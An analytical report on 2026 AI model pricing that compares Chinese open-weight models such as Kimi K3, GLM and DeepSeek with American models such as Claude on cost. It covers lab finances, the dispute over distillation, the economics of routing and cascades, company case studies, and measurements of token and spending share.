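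In late August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from hosting the model, in line with the terms it had outlined to other large users, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). A host that gives Moonshot the full 30% has to charge at least 1.43 times its own costs (1 ÷ 0.7) to break even. The difference helps pay for Moonshot's research, much as part of the price of Claude helps pay for Anthropic's.

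The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides had not agreed on how to count the tokens. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* pointed out that the party counting the tokens would also be the one paying. Outlook Business reported that Moonshot already had similar agreements with smaller platforms, including the Chinese IT company Chinasoft.

K3's larger size explains only part of why it is so much more expensive than DeepSeek's models. It has about twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro, but its output price in July was 17 times as high. Moonshot also charged more because it had the best open-weight model on the market.

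### Margins and losses

Two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, publish accounts. MiniMax develops language models and video tools and also went public in 2026. The table gives both labs' results for the first half of 2026. Z.ai's figures, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, come from *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026). MiniMax's come from *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026). The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay and similar items.

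| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Direct cost of sales | $104 million | $96 million |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |

Overall, both companies took in more from customers than it cost to serve them, so they were not subsidising their prices in the narrow sense of selling below that cost. Z.ai's API business had a gross margin of 24.6%, up from slightly below zero a year earlier.

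If research is counted as well as serving, the subsidy was large. Each company spent more than twice its revenue on research and development. After serving costs, Z.ai's revenue covered only about an eighth of its research spending. To cover both, it would have had to charge about three times as much for the same sales. Tripling the price of GLM-5.2 would bring its output to about $13 per million tokens, more than the price of Sonnet 5 but only about a quarter of the price of Fable 5. Investors' money accounts for a good part of the price gap between Z.ai and Anthropic's cheaper models, but for much less of the gap with Anthropic's most expensive model.

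Sales growth could end Z.ai's losses without a price rise. *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that the company's sales in August alone came close to those of the whole first half. At the first half's API margin, the gross profit from a month like that would pay for about 60% of a month's research at the first half's rate of spending. The margin may have been higher by August, since Z.ai said that its serving cost per token had fallen about 80% since January while its average API price had roughly doubled. But the increase in gross profit in the first half paid for less than 30% of the increase in research spending, so research spending may keep rising by more than gross profit.

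The doubled price is also some evidence that labs aren't seeking market share regardless of profit. Z.ai raised prices while its token volume grew more than fortyfold, and DeepSeek later raised its prices too. Gordon's claim that Chinese companies were willing to sacrifice margins to make their models a standard fits MiniMax better. Its chief executive, Yan Junjie, said the next version of its M3 model should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch and that the company would pass the savings on through lower prices, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). He still expected margins to improve. Z.ai also priced its small GLM-5.3-Flash at about a tenth of GLM-5.2's price.

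In July Z.ai raised HK$31.4 billion, about $4 billion, by selling new shares, enough to cover almost seven years of losses at the first half's rate. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May and was preparing to list in Hong Kong. DeepSeek publishes no accounts. American labs also rely on investors, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. But Z.ai and MiniMax each spend around $600 million a year on research, so they have far less to recover from customers than a lab that needs to raise money on Anthropic's scale.

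### The distillation dispute

American officials attribute the small research budgets to distillation, a method in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They say Chinese labs used it to copy abilities that American labs paid to develop.

The method itself is ordinary. DeepSeek used it openly to build V4. The lab first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then taught a single model to imitate all of them. The student wrote its own answers, and training reduced a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

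D = average of log(p_student ÷ p_teacher), taken over text that the student writes

Here p is the probability that each model gives to a token. D is large when the student gives high probabilities to tokens to which its teacher gives low probabilities, and zero when their probabilities are the same. DeepSeek could compare the probabilities because it owned the teachers. Someone using a rival's closed model generally sees only the text, so they have to use a cruder method, collecting many answers and training the student to reproduce them.

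The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to help develop K3, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of putting the company on a trade blacklist. Officials also accused Moonshot of acquiring chips illegally. The company denies both accusations and says K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of illicitly accessing its models, according to a report linked from *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026).

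Press accounts report the accusation against Moonshot and the denial, but they include no logs, account records or test results that would let an outsider judge. Moonshot unveiled K3 five weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, which is enough time for a last round of training on another model's answers but not for training a model of K3's size from scratch. If Moonshot learned from Claude on a large scale, it probably used earlier versions as well. Anthropic does not sell its services in China, but that does not rule out access. Liu describes a video creator in Chengdu who reached Claude through a private network and an intermediary until his account was blocked, which had happened before.

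Moonshot's defence is also incomplete. The architecture is public and clearly Moonshot's own work, and it explains why K3 is efficient, but it does not show where the training data came from.

Distillation would certainly be cheap. A billion output tokens from Fable 5 cost $50,000 at list price, while MiniMax spent $297 million on research in six months. But distillation reduces only research costs, and a model with 104 billion active parameters costs the same to serve whatever text it learned from. Z.ai's accounts give a rough idea of how much distillation could lower prices, although the accusation here is against Moonshot. Suppose Z.ai's research bill would have been twice as large without copying. To cover that larger bill and its serving costs from the first half's sales, Z.ai would have had to charge about five times as much, or $23 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, which is still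 less than half the price of Fable 5.

Distillation's effect on ability could be more important. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may reach a given standard with a smaller network than it would otherwise need, and a smaller network is cheaper to run. Distillation might therefore do more to explain why cheap Chinese models are good enough for American companies to consider than why they are cheap. Measuring the effect would require training a second K3 without the disputed data, which only Moonshot could do.

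## How companies split work between cheap and expensive models

A company can use both Claude and Kimi by having its software send some jobs to each, a practice known as routing. Most of the companies in the July article did this instead of dropping their American suppliers. The saving depends on how many jobs the cheap model can handle and how reliably the company catches the model's mistakes.

A complete routing system takes each job through four steps:

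1. Classify the job by estimating how hard it is and how much harm a wrong answer would do.
2. Pick the cheapest model likely to do it well enough.
3. Check the result with a software test, another model or a person.
4. Pass failures to a stronger model.

Requests are hard to classify by difficulty because their length is a poor guide. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) notes that "Is this contract valid?" may require legal expertise, while extracting every email address from a long document is easy. Routing software therefore sorts requests by the type of task, how much material the model has to combine and how many constraints the answer must meet. Some companies have a small language model label each request easy, medium or hard. Fixed rules often send medical, legal and security questions straight to the strongest model,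 even when they look simple.

Not every system uses all four steps. A router picks a model for each request before any model has answered, and the customer gets that model's answer. A cascade sends every request to the cheap model first and moves on to a stronger one only if the answer fails a check. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that real systems often combine several methods. For long jobs such as writing software, companies may use an expensive model as a planner. It breaks the job into pieces and writes instructions for each, and cheaper models carry them out.

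The average cost per task with a router is the average of the models' costs, weighted by the share of tasks each one handles. In the November figures from Artificial Analysis, a task cost $3.15 on Fable 5 and $0.86 on Kimi K3. If a router sends 30% of tasks to Fable 5 and the rest to K3, the average cost is 0.3 × $3.15 + 0.7 × $0.86 = $1.55 per task, about half the cost of using Fable 5 for everything.

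Splitting the work saves less if the hard requests are also longer. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which the expensive model's tokens cost 25 times as much and it receives 2% of requests. If all requests are the same length, the bill is about 94% lower than if the expensive model handled everything. If the hard requests each use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the bill is less than a third lower.

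A router also has to predict which requests the cheap model will get wrong, and the model's average success rate is not enough for that. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one 99%, and the company wants 98%. A router that cannot distinguish easy requests from hard ones has to send 89% of them to the expensive model, so the company saves only about 11% even if that model costs 25 times as much.

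### When trying the cheap model first pays

A cascade always pays for the cheap model and the check, and pays for the expensive model only when the cheap answer fails:

average cost = cheap cost + checking cost + (1 − pass rate) × expensive cost

This is less than the cost of going straight to the expensive model if

pass rate > (cheap cost + checking cost) ÷ expensive cost

Ignoring the cost of checking, the break-even pass rate for K3 and Fable 5 is $0.86 ÷ $3.15, or about 27%. If K3's answers pass 60% of the time, the average cost is $0.86 + 0.4 × $3.15 = $2.12, a third less than using Fable 5 alone. If they pass only 20% of the time, the average cost is $3.38, or 7% more. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost three cents per task in the same figures, so it would break even if one answer in a hundred passed.

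These figures assume that the alternative is Fable 5 at its usual cost. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Kimi K3*, a newer comparison by Artificial Analysis, lists K3 at $2.00 per task and Fable 5.1 at $7.63, both at maximum reasoning effort. The break-even rate is almost the same at those prices, at 26%. But at its lowest effort setting, Fable 5.1 cost $2.37 and outscored K3 by 47 points to 44. K3's answers would have to pass 84% of the time to break even with that setting. Some companies could save more by turning down Claude's reasoning effort than by adding a Chinese model.

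Checking can cost more than the models. A $1 check raises the break-even rate for K3 and Fable 5 from 27% to 59%, and a check that costs more than $2.29 makes the cascade more expensive than using Fable 5 alone, even if every K3 answer passes. An engineer's five-minute check, at $5 as before, is above that limit. If the engineer would have to check Fable 5's work too, the $5 is added to both models' costs, and the break-even rate is ($0.86 + $5) ÷ ($3.15 + $5), or 72%.

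Undetected errors are more dangerous because they lower the bill. Suppose K3 gets 60% of tasks right and the check passes those answers plus a quarter of the wrong ones. The pass rate rises to 70% and the average cost falls from $2.12 to $1.81, but 10% of all tasks now go out with a wrong answer. The company saves about $1.35 per task compared with using Fable 5 alone, or $13.45 for each undetected error. The cascade loses money if Fable 5 would have done those tasks correctly and each mistake costs more than $13.45 to fix.

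Whether a check can catch such errors depends on the work. Software can confirm that the data extracted from an invoice includes a date and a numeric total, but it can't confirm that they are correct without going back to the original. Legal work is even harder to check, because a document that is about 90% right can easily pass a quick review. In a July test of legal tasks by Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2's work met 91.0% of the individual criteria, close to Fable 5's 93.6%. But even Fable 5, at about $18.90 per task, met every criterion on only 14.2% of tasks.

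Code suits a cascade better because developers can run tests on it. On a coding benchmark, the hosting company Together AI put the cost per attempt at $4.65 for K3 and $13.41 for Fable 5. That gives a break-even rate of 35%, and K3 solved about 68% of its attempts. If tests caught every failure at no cost, trying K3 first would cost about $8.90 per task on average, a third less than using Fable 5 alone. Real test suites miss some bugs, so the saving would be smaller.

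### Savings and quality in research

Researchers were studying these methods years before Chinese models became a concern for investors. FrugalGPT, a 2023 system by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, used a small trained model to score each answer and tried the next model in line if the score was too low. Its developers reported savings of up to 98% while matching the accuracy of the best single model, according to a review by Elbakoury and colleagues. In one detailed example, the system matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the cost.

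RouteLLM, a router that Ong and colleagues introduced in 2024, sent each question to either GPT-4 or a weaker model, Mixtral. It was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. On a test of conversation, it kept about 95% of GPT-4's score at 27% of the cost. On school mathematics problems, it kept 87% of the score at two thirds of the cost, so savings on one kind of work are a poor guide to savings on another.

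The loss of quality also depends on how far apart the two models are in ability. When a third early system, Hybrid LLM, sent 40% of questions to the smaller model, measured answer quality did not fall if the models were close in ability, but it fell by 10.3% for a badly matched pair. This matters for the July argument because K3 is much closer to Fable 5 than earlier Chinese models were to their American rivals, so companies can move more work to it before quality suffers.

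Recent studies find that cascades work but that extra stages add little. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested combinations of eight models on five benchmarks. For the same budget, the best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. One likely reason is that models often get the same questions wrong. The benchmarks consist of short questions and programming problems, so the results may not carry over to agent jobs that run for hours.

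Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, used this overlap in errors by letting the small model decline questions instead of always passing them to the large model, which would probably have failed as well. Costs fell by 13% and errors by 5%, while the share of unanswered questions rose by 4.1%.

Other results are less favourable to cascades. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns a dollar cost to mistakes and finds that, ignoring waiting time, sending everything to the large model generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents. One cascade still beat the large model in most of the scenarios tested. The 10-cent threshold is far below the $13 in the example above, probably because the models in that study cost much less per question than an agent task does on Fable 5, so there was less to save.

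*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studies cascades for grading AI answers. On seven test datasets, a cascade matched the best language-model judge at 6% to 47% of its cost. In another comparison, the cascade was 1.4 points less accurate than the best single judge, and the gap widened to 3.0 points when the researchers set the passing threshold on separate data, as a company would have to do.

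### Cursor's test

The best-documented company case comes from Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI. The July article says that Cursor priced building a web browser at just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with the work split between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own model, Composer. Those costs are correct, but they come from a test in which agents rebuilt SQLite, a database program, in the programming language Rust. Lin describes the test in Cursor's own account, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The browser was an earlier experiment, which Fortune (2026) covered in January.

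Lin gave the agents SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code or internet access. Planner agents divided the work and worker agents wrote the code. He then tested the code on millions of database queries with known answers, a test the agents did not know about. After four hours, the four main configurations scored between 73% and 85%, and all eventually reached 100%. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the costs from Cursor's chart, including those of two extra runs that Lin graded only informally.

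| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 (informal) | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 (informal) | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

The eightfold saving in the July article is relative to GPT-5.5, but splitting the work saved 74% compared with using Opus 4.8 alone and 31% compared with using only Grok 4.5, an American model.

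The eightfold cost gap also came more from token use than from token prices. The Decoder reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus and Composer run 2.6 billion. The GPT-5.5 run therefore used 5.7 times as many tokens, at an average price only 1.4 times as high (about 72 cents per million tokens, compared with 52 cents). Lin gives a single cost for each configuration, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in token use would recur in a second run.

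The whole job cost two thirds more when Fable 5 did the planning than when Opus 4.8, a less capable model, did it. Fable 5's planning cost slightly less because it used far fewer tokens, even at twice the price per token. But the worker models it directed used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8.

Anthropic kept the most valuable part of the work, the planning, but lost most of the revenue. The worker models cost $411, leaving about $928 for Opus 4.8's planning, more than two thirds of the bill for a small fraction of the tokens. If Opus 4.8 had done all the work, Anthropic would have received $5,153.

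#### Composer's Chinese foundations

The cheaper run used Anthropic's Opus and Cursor's Composer, so it did not involve buying anything from a Chinese lab. But Cursor says it built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The base model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor then trained it further for coding, and The Decoder reports that this extra training took 85% of the computing budget for Composer 2.5.

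Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. In Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), the model scored 62 on a set of coding tasks, against 66 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5. Its faster and more expensive version cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.10 for Opus 4.7 and $4.82 for GPT-5.5. Chinese open-weight models can therefore take work from OpenAI and Anthropic when customers pay an American company for a product built on them. Cursor may depend on Moonshot only temporarily, as Cursor is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

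Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. Its software works with all models, so it stands to benefit from the search for savings, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by OODA Loop. SpaceX has also bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, so the two cheapest configurations in the table both rely on models from the same group.

### What other companies report

In most of the other named cases, companies also keep American models for the hardest part of the work. The companies' own executives supplied nearly all the figures, and a company that tried a cheap model and went back has little reason to tell a reporter. The cases are therefore good evidence of how companies divide the work, but they cannot show how often dividing it saves money.

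Telnyx, which lost its flat-rate access to Claude, now runs 1,400 agents on Z.ai's models, according to The Next Web. Fable plans the work, open-weight models carry it out and OpenAI's Sol reviews the results. Using a different lab's model as the reviewer makes sense, since Lin found that varied reviewers catch different mistakes and that reviewing costs much less than doing the work. Telnyx's chief executive, David Casem, quoted a figure of $100,000 a day for Claude, but the article gives no figure for what the company pays now. Telnyx also sells access to Chinese models on its own servers (*State-of-the-Art Open Source LLMs Now Available*, 2026), so it has a reason to recommend them and can run them more cheaply than most companies can.

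Harvey, a startup that makes AI tools for lawyers, trained its own version of GLM-5.2 and let it call Fable 5 when a task looks hard. Here the cheap model decides when to ask for help. Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, gave no figure for the saving, but the hosting company Fireworks AI, which worked with Harvey, tested a similar arrangement with older models on 100 legal tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks that met every criterion | Total cost | Cost per successful task |
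|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 |

GLM called Opus less than once per task on average. With only 100 tasks, the lead of 18 to 14 could easily be due to chance, but the difference in cost is too large to be. All three set-ups failed on more than 80 tasks, so a lawyer would still have to check everything, and at a lawyer's hourly rate that would cost far more than any of the models.

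Harvey has since trained a legal model, Tenet, on top of Kimi K3. The training took two months on around 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or more than 200,000 chip-hours. Only a company with a great deal of similar work can earn back that investment. Harvey also reports that a specially trained GLM-5.2 extracts information from documents more accurately than the strongest rival models, at about a tenth of the cost.

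Coinbase is the most widely quoted example. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in June that the company had cut its AI spending roughly in half while using more tokens. He described several changes at once, although The Next Web attributes the savings to a push towards the Chinese models Kimi and GLM. In a post quoted in Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*, Armstrong said that Coinbase was "experimenting with defaulting to" these models and that engineers could still choose others. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* adds that the company introduced automatic routing, told developers to send less text with each request and raised the share of input it could reuse from its cache from 5% to 60%.

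The change in caching alone could account for much of the saving. With Anthropic's 90% discount for cached tokens, the average price of an input token falls from 95.5% to 46% of the full price, before the fee for storing the text. That would cut the input bill by 52% without any change of model. Armstrong gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the halving in Coinbase's bill came from using Chinese models.

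DoorDash and Airbnb provide no figures for savings. Andy Fang, DoorDash's technology chief, said that the company sends "lower-level work" to Kimi and gets better quality for less money. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but Qwen is one of 13 models at the company, according to the Lowy Institute, so its use there is weak evidence of how much work has moved. Like Cursor, Airbnb faces a congressional inquiry over its use of Chinese models.

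Some companies have moved all or nearly all of their work off expensive models. Detail, a startup that finds software bugs, shifted 90% of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to GLM and a model of its own. Lindy, an AI startup with more than two dozen employees, was spending more on Anthropic than on its payroll. In June it moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which its chief executive, Crivello, called "just 10x cheaper" in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). He said the switch had saved millions of dollars. According to Digital Today, he also said Lindy could return to Anthropic if its next model were dramatically cheaper.

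## How much usage and spending has moved to Chinese models

The companies that talk to reporters about switching are a small, self-selected group. Several organisations measure the wider market. In the second half of 2026, their figures for Chinese or open-weight models ranged from about 6% of companies to more than 70% of tokens. Most of these figures can be true at once because some count tokens and others count money or companies, and each covers a different group of customers.

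### Tokens on OpenRouter

In one week of July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that US firms used on the marketplace OpenRouter, The Next Web reported. In mid-July, Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places in OpenRouter's weekly ranking, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

Worldwide, Chinese models have processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter since about the start of May. Tencent News counted 19 consecutive weeks to mid-September. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, counted 24 weeks to 11 October. In the final week, Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens and American models 18.97 trillion.

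Those two totals probably leave out many models. All models together processed 172 trillion tokens that week, 66 trillion more than the two totals combined. The five most-used Chinese models processed almost 82 trillion of the Chinese total, leaving less than 5 trillion for all other Chinese models on the site combined. Counting only the ten or so most popular models would produce this pattern. The ratio of more than four to one is therefore unreliable, but Chinese models did process at least half of all tokens.

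Chinese models took more than 30% of business traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace every week from February and nearly half at mid-year, according to a CNBC count reported by Tencent News. *Chinese AI Models* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Chinese share of "US enterprise token traffic" at 46%. This is probably a similar OpenRouter figure, but because the paper doesn't name the marketplace, the figure appears to cover all American companies.

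OpenRouter is a small part of the market. In late 2025 it processed just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to the venture capital firm a16z. By October 2026 OpenRouter's volume had grown to about 25 trillion a day, but many of those tokens were very cheap. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* gives a figure of $140 million a year for OpenRouter and a fee of roughly 5%. If the $140 million is OpenRouter's own revenue from that fee, customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so it took in $2.8 billion about every two weeks.

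OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are developers who come to compare models, pay by the token and can switch by changing a few lines of settings. A company content with Claude has little reason to use a marketplace, since it can buy from Anthropic or through its cloud provider. OpenRouter's figures also leave out subscriptions. Jon Gordner, whose startup Comment.io is developing a writing tool for programmers and AI agents, said in a story carried by the radio station WNYC that he gets value from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models partly because their monthly plans offer tokens at a huge discount. OpenRouter's figures are best read as an early sign of what price-conscious developers do when switching is easy. TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper* reports a finding by the consultancy Juniper Research that the leading US labs' combined share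 on OpenRouter had fallen from around 70% in 2025 to around 30%.

### Tokens on company gateways

A gateway is software that connects a company's programs to the models they call and lets the company manage several suppliers in one place. Two gateway operators publish usage figures.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (Vercel, 2026) counts traffic as open-weight only if it goes to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot or Z.ai on their own servers. All four labs are Chinese, so the open-weight share is in effect a measure of Chinese labs' share. It understates that share because it omits Alibaba's Qwen and any Chinese model that another company hosts. The open-weight share rose from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June and 36% in July. It reached 56% in August, according to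 *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). In October, heise online (2026) reported that it had passed 70% for the first time.

Databricks sells data software to large companies, and its index draws on more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens in the index rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November. Established companies were therefore moving in the same direction as Vercel's developers, but from a lower starting point.

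The Databricks figure counts American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, along with Chinese ones. The American part may be small, since Fortune reported in August that Llama had dropped below 1% of the volume routed through OpenRouter. The figure also covers only models that Databricks hosts itself. It excludes tokens that companies send through the gateway to outside suppliers, so it could overstate the open-weight share.

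### How many companies use Chinese models

The research firm IDC surveyed 260 decision-makers at US companies with more than 1,000 employees. 47% said their company used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, and one in five reported extensive use. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the first figure would be about six percentage points. A company that tried Qwen in one pilot project counts the same toward the 47% as one that runs its customer service on it, so the survey doesn't measure usage volume or spending.

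Ramp provides company cards and bill payment, so it can see which suppliers its customers pay. Its sample covered more than 70,000 US businesses in August (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*) and more than 85,000 by November (SaaStr, 2026, *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3*). The widely quoted figures of 43.8% for Anthropic and 39.8% for OpenAI are from August and first appeared in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The table adds the months on either side, from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and, for October, from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

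| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | AI-spending businesses that pay a model-serving platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 5.8% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 6.1% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 6.4% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |

The percentages in the middle columns overlap because a business can pay more than one supplier, so they are not market shares. In October, 56.8% of the businesses paid for AI of any kind, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. As The Decoder pointed out, the index counts who pays each supplier, not how much they use or spend. A company could move nine tenths of its work to DeepSeek, keep one Claude subscription and still count as an Anthropic customer. Ramp's customers are also disproportionately technology companies, and its data exclude large corporations that use other expense systems.

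Ramp uses the last column as a proxy for use of Chinese and open-weight models. Model-serving platforms offer hundreds of models, including closed ones, so some of their customers may never use a Chinese model. Ramp also misses much of the use of Chinese models. A company that downloads GLM and runs it on rented servers pays the server provider, not Z.ai. A company that uses Kimi K3 through Amazon, which has offered the model since 18 September, pays Amazon. A company that buys Cursor's Composer, which is built on a Kimi model, pays Cursor.

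These blind spots explain part of the gap between IDC's 47% and Ramp's 6%. IDC's companies are also larger and have more departments where someone might try a Chinese model. Vercel's figure falls between the two. In June, about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in a live product or process. That count is broader than Vercel's token figures and includes American open-weight models. Many of the companies in IDC's 47% had probably not gone beyond trials or minor uses.

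Few companies use model-serving platforms, but those that do spend heavily on AI, which is a concern for the American labs. In June the median company on these platforms spent $248 per employee, about 23 times as much as the median company that paid for AI at all. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. If the heaviest spenders are the first to try cheap models, the 6% of companies on these platforms could control a large part of the spending, but Ramp did not publish that share.

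### Who receives the money

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on language-model APIs, nearly twice OpenAI's share, but it doesn't give the source or date of the estimate. If OpenAI has about 28%, then Google, the Chinese labs and all other providers combined have roughly 17%. The estimate excludes subscriptions and may not count what companies spend on running open-weight models themselves.

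Anthropic is also far ahead in the gateways' spending data. It received 65% of spending on Vercel in July for 30% of the tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). On Databricks, it received 70.1% of spending on closed models in early November, so its share of all spending was lower. Both companies calculate spending by multiplying tokens by list prices, so their figures count usage at full price even when a large customer negotiated a discount or a lab gave the usage away without disclosing it.

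An earlier a16z survey of chief information officers at large companies found nearly the opposite. OpenAI received about 56% of their AI spending, and 78% of the companies used its models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic. The timing probably explains part of the disagreement, because Anthropic was already gaining share and the executives expected the gains to continue. The survey also covered large companies, while software developers are heavily represented on Vercel.

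None of these measures shows a Chinese lab close to the lead in spending. Tencent News reported that developers on OpenRouter had spent more on Anthropic than on OpenAI for 133 weeks in a row until the week of 7 to 13 September, when OpenAI moved ahead with its cheaper GPT-6 models.

### From token share to spending share

A supplier can process most of the tokens and receive very little of the money. If Chinese models process a share *s* of tokens, their share of spending is:

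spending share = (s × Chinese price) ÷ (s × Chinese price + (1 − s) × other price)

Chinese models' share of tokens doesn't show their share of spending unless prices are also known. Suppose they process 60% of tokens at $0.87 per million, DeepSeek V4-Pro's output price in July, and the rest cost $50 per million, as on Fable 5. For every million tokens processed, customers pay about $0.52 for the Chinese part and $20 for the rest, so Chinese models get 2.5% of the money. With the same token share but prices of $4.40 and $15, the two parts cost $2.64 and $6, and Chinese models get 31%.

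Vercel publishes shares of both usage and spending, which is enough to calculate the average price gap. The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols, who did the same calculation.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price as a multiple of open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
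| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

In practice, the gap is far smaller than 57 to 1 because customers rarely choose between the two extremes. In Fable 5's first month of general use, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent on them, according to Ramp. Input and cached tokens, which are cheaper, also outnumber output tokens in most work. The gap narrowed in July as customers took up Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel noted that open-weight models had until then gained volume for months without gaining revenue. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the increase in open-weight spending in July.

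Chinese models processed 57% of US firms' tokens on OpenRouter, which would be between 12% and 18% of spending if other models cost 6 to 10 times as much per token. At August's multiple of 7.8, their 30.9% token share on Databricks would be about 5% of spending. A 70% token share on Vercel would be about 23%, or more if the price gap narrowed during the autumn. Chinese models would need about 89% of the tokens to receive half of the spending at the August multiple.

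Token counts also overstate how much work the cheap models do, because a model such as K3 can need many more tokens for the same job. Spending share, on the other hand, understates competition from the Chinese labs. It measures the revenue they earned, which can be much less than the revenue the American labs lost.

### How much customers could save

In their 2025 paper *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue used OpenRouter data to compare open and closed models. They found that open models typically reached about 90% of the performance of closed models at release and cost 87% less to run, yet closed models had about 80% of usage. They estimated that users worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was both better and cheaper.

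The average price gap has barely changed since then. Vaughan-Nichols also put it at 87% for August 2026, and OpenRouter's analysts estimated that Chinese models save customers 60% to 90% compared with the leading American ones, according to Fortune. But more customers now take the saving. On Vercel, open-weight models went from less than 10% of tokens in December 2025 to a majority eight months later, and on OpenRouter closed models' share of usage has fallen well below 80%. Nagle and Yue were puzzled that so few people used models that were nearly as good and much cheaper. This is largely no longer true of developers who can switch freely, but it is still true of Ramp's customers.

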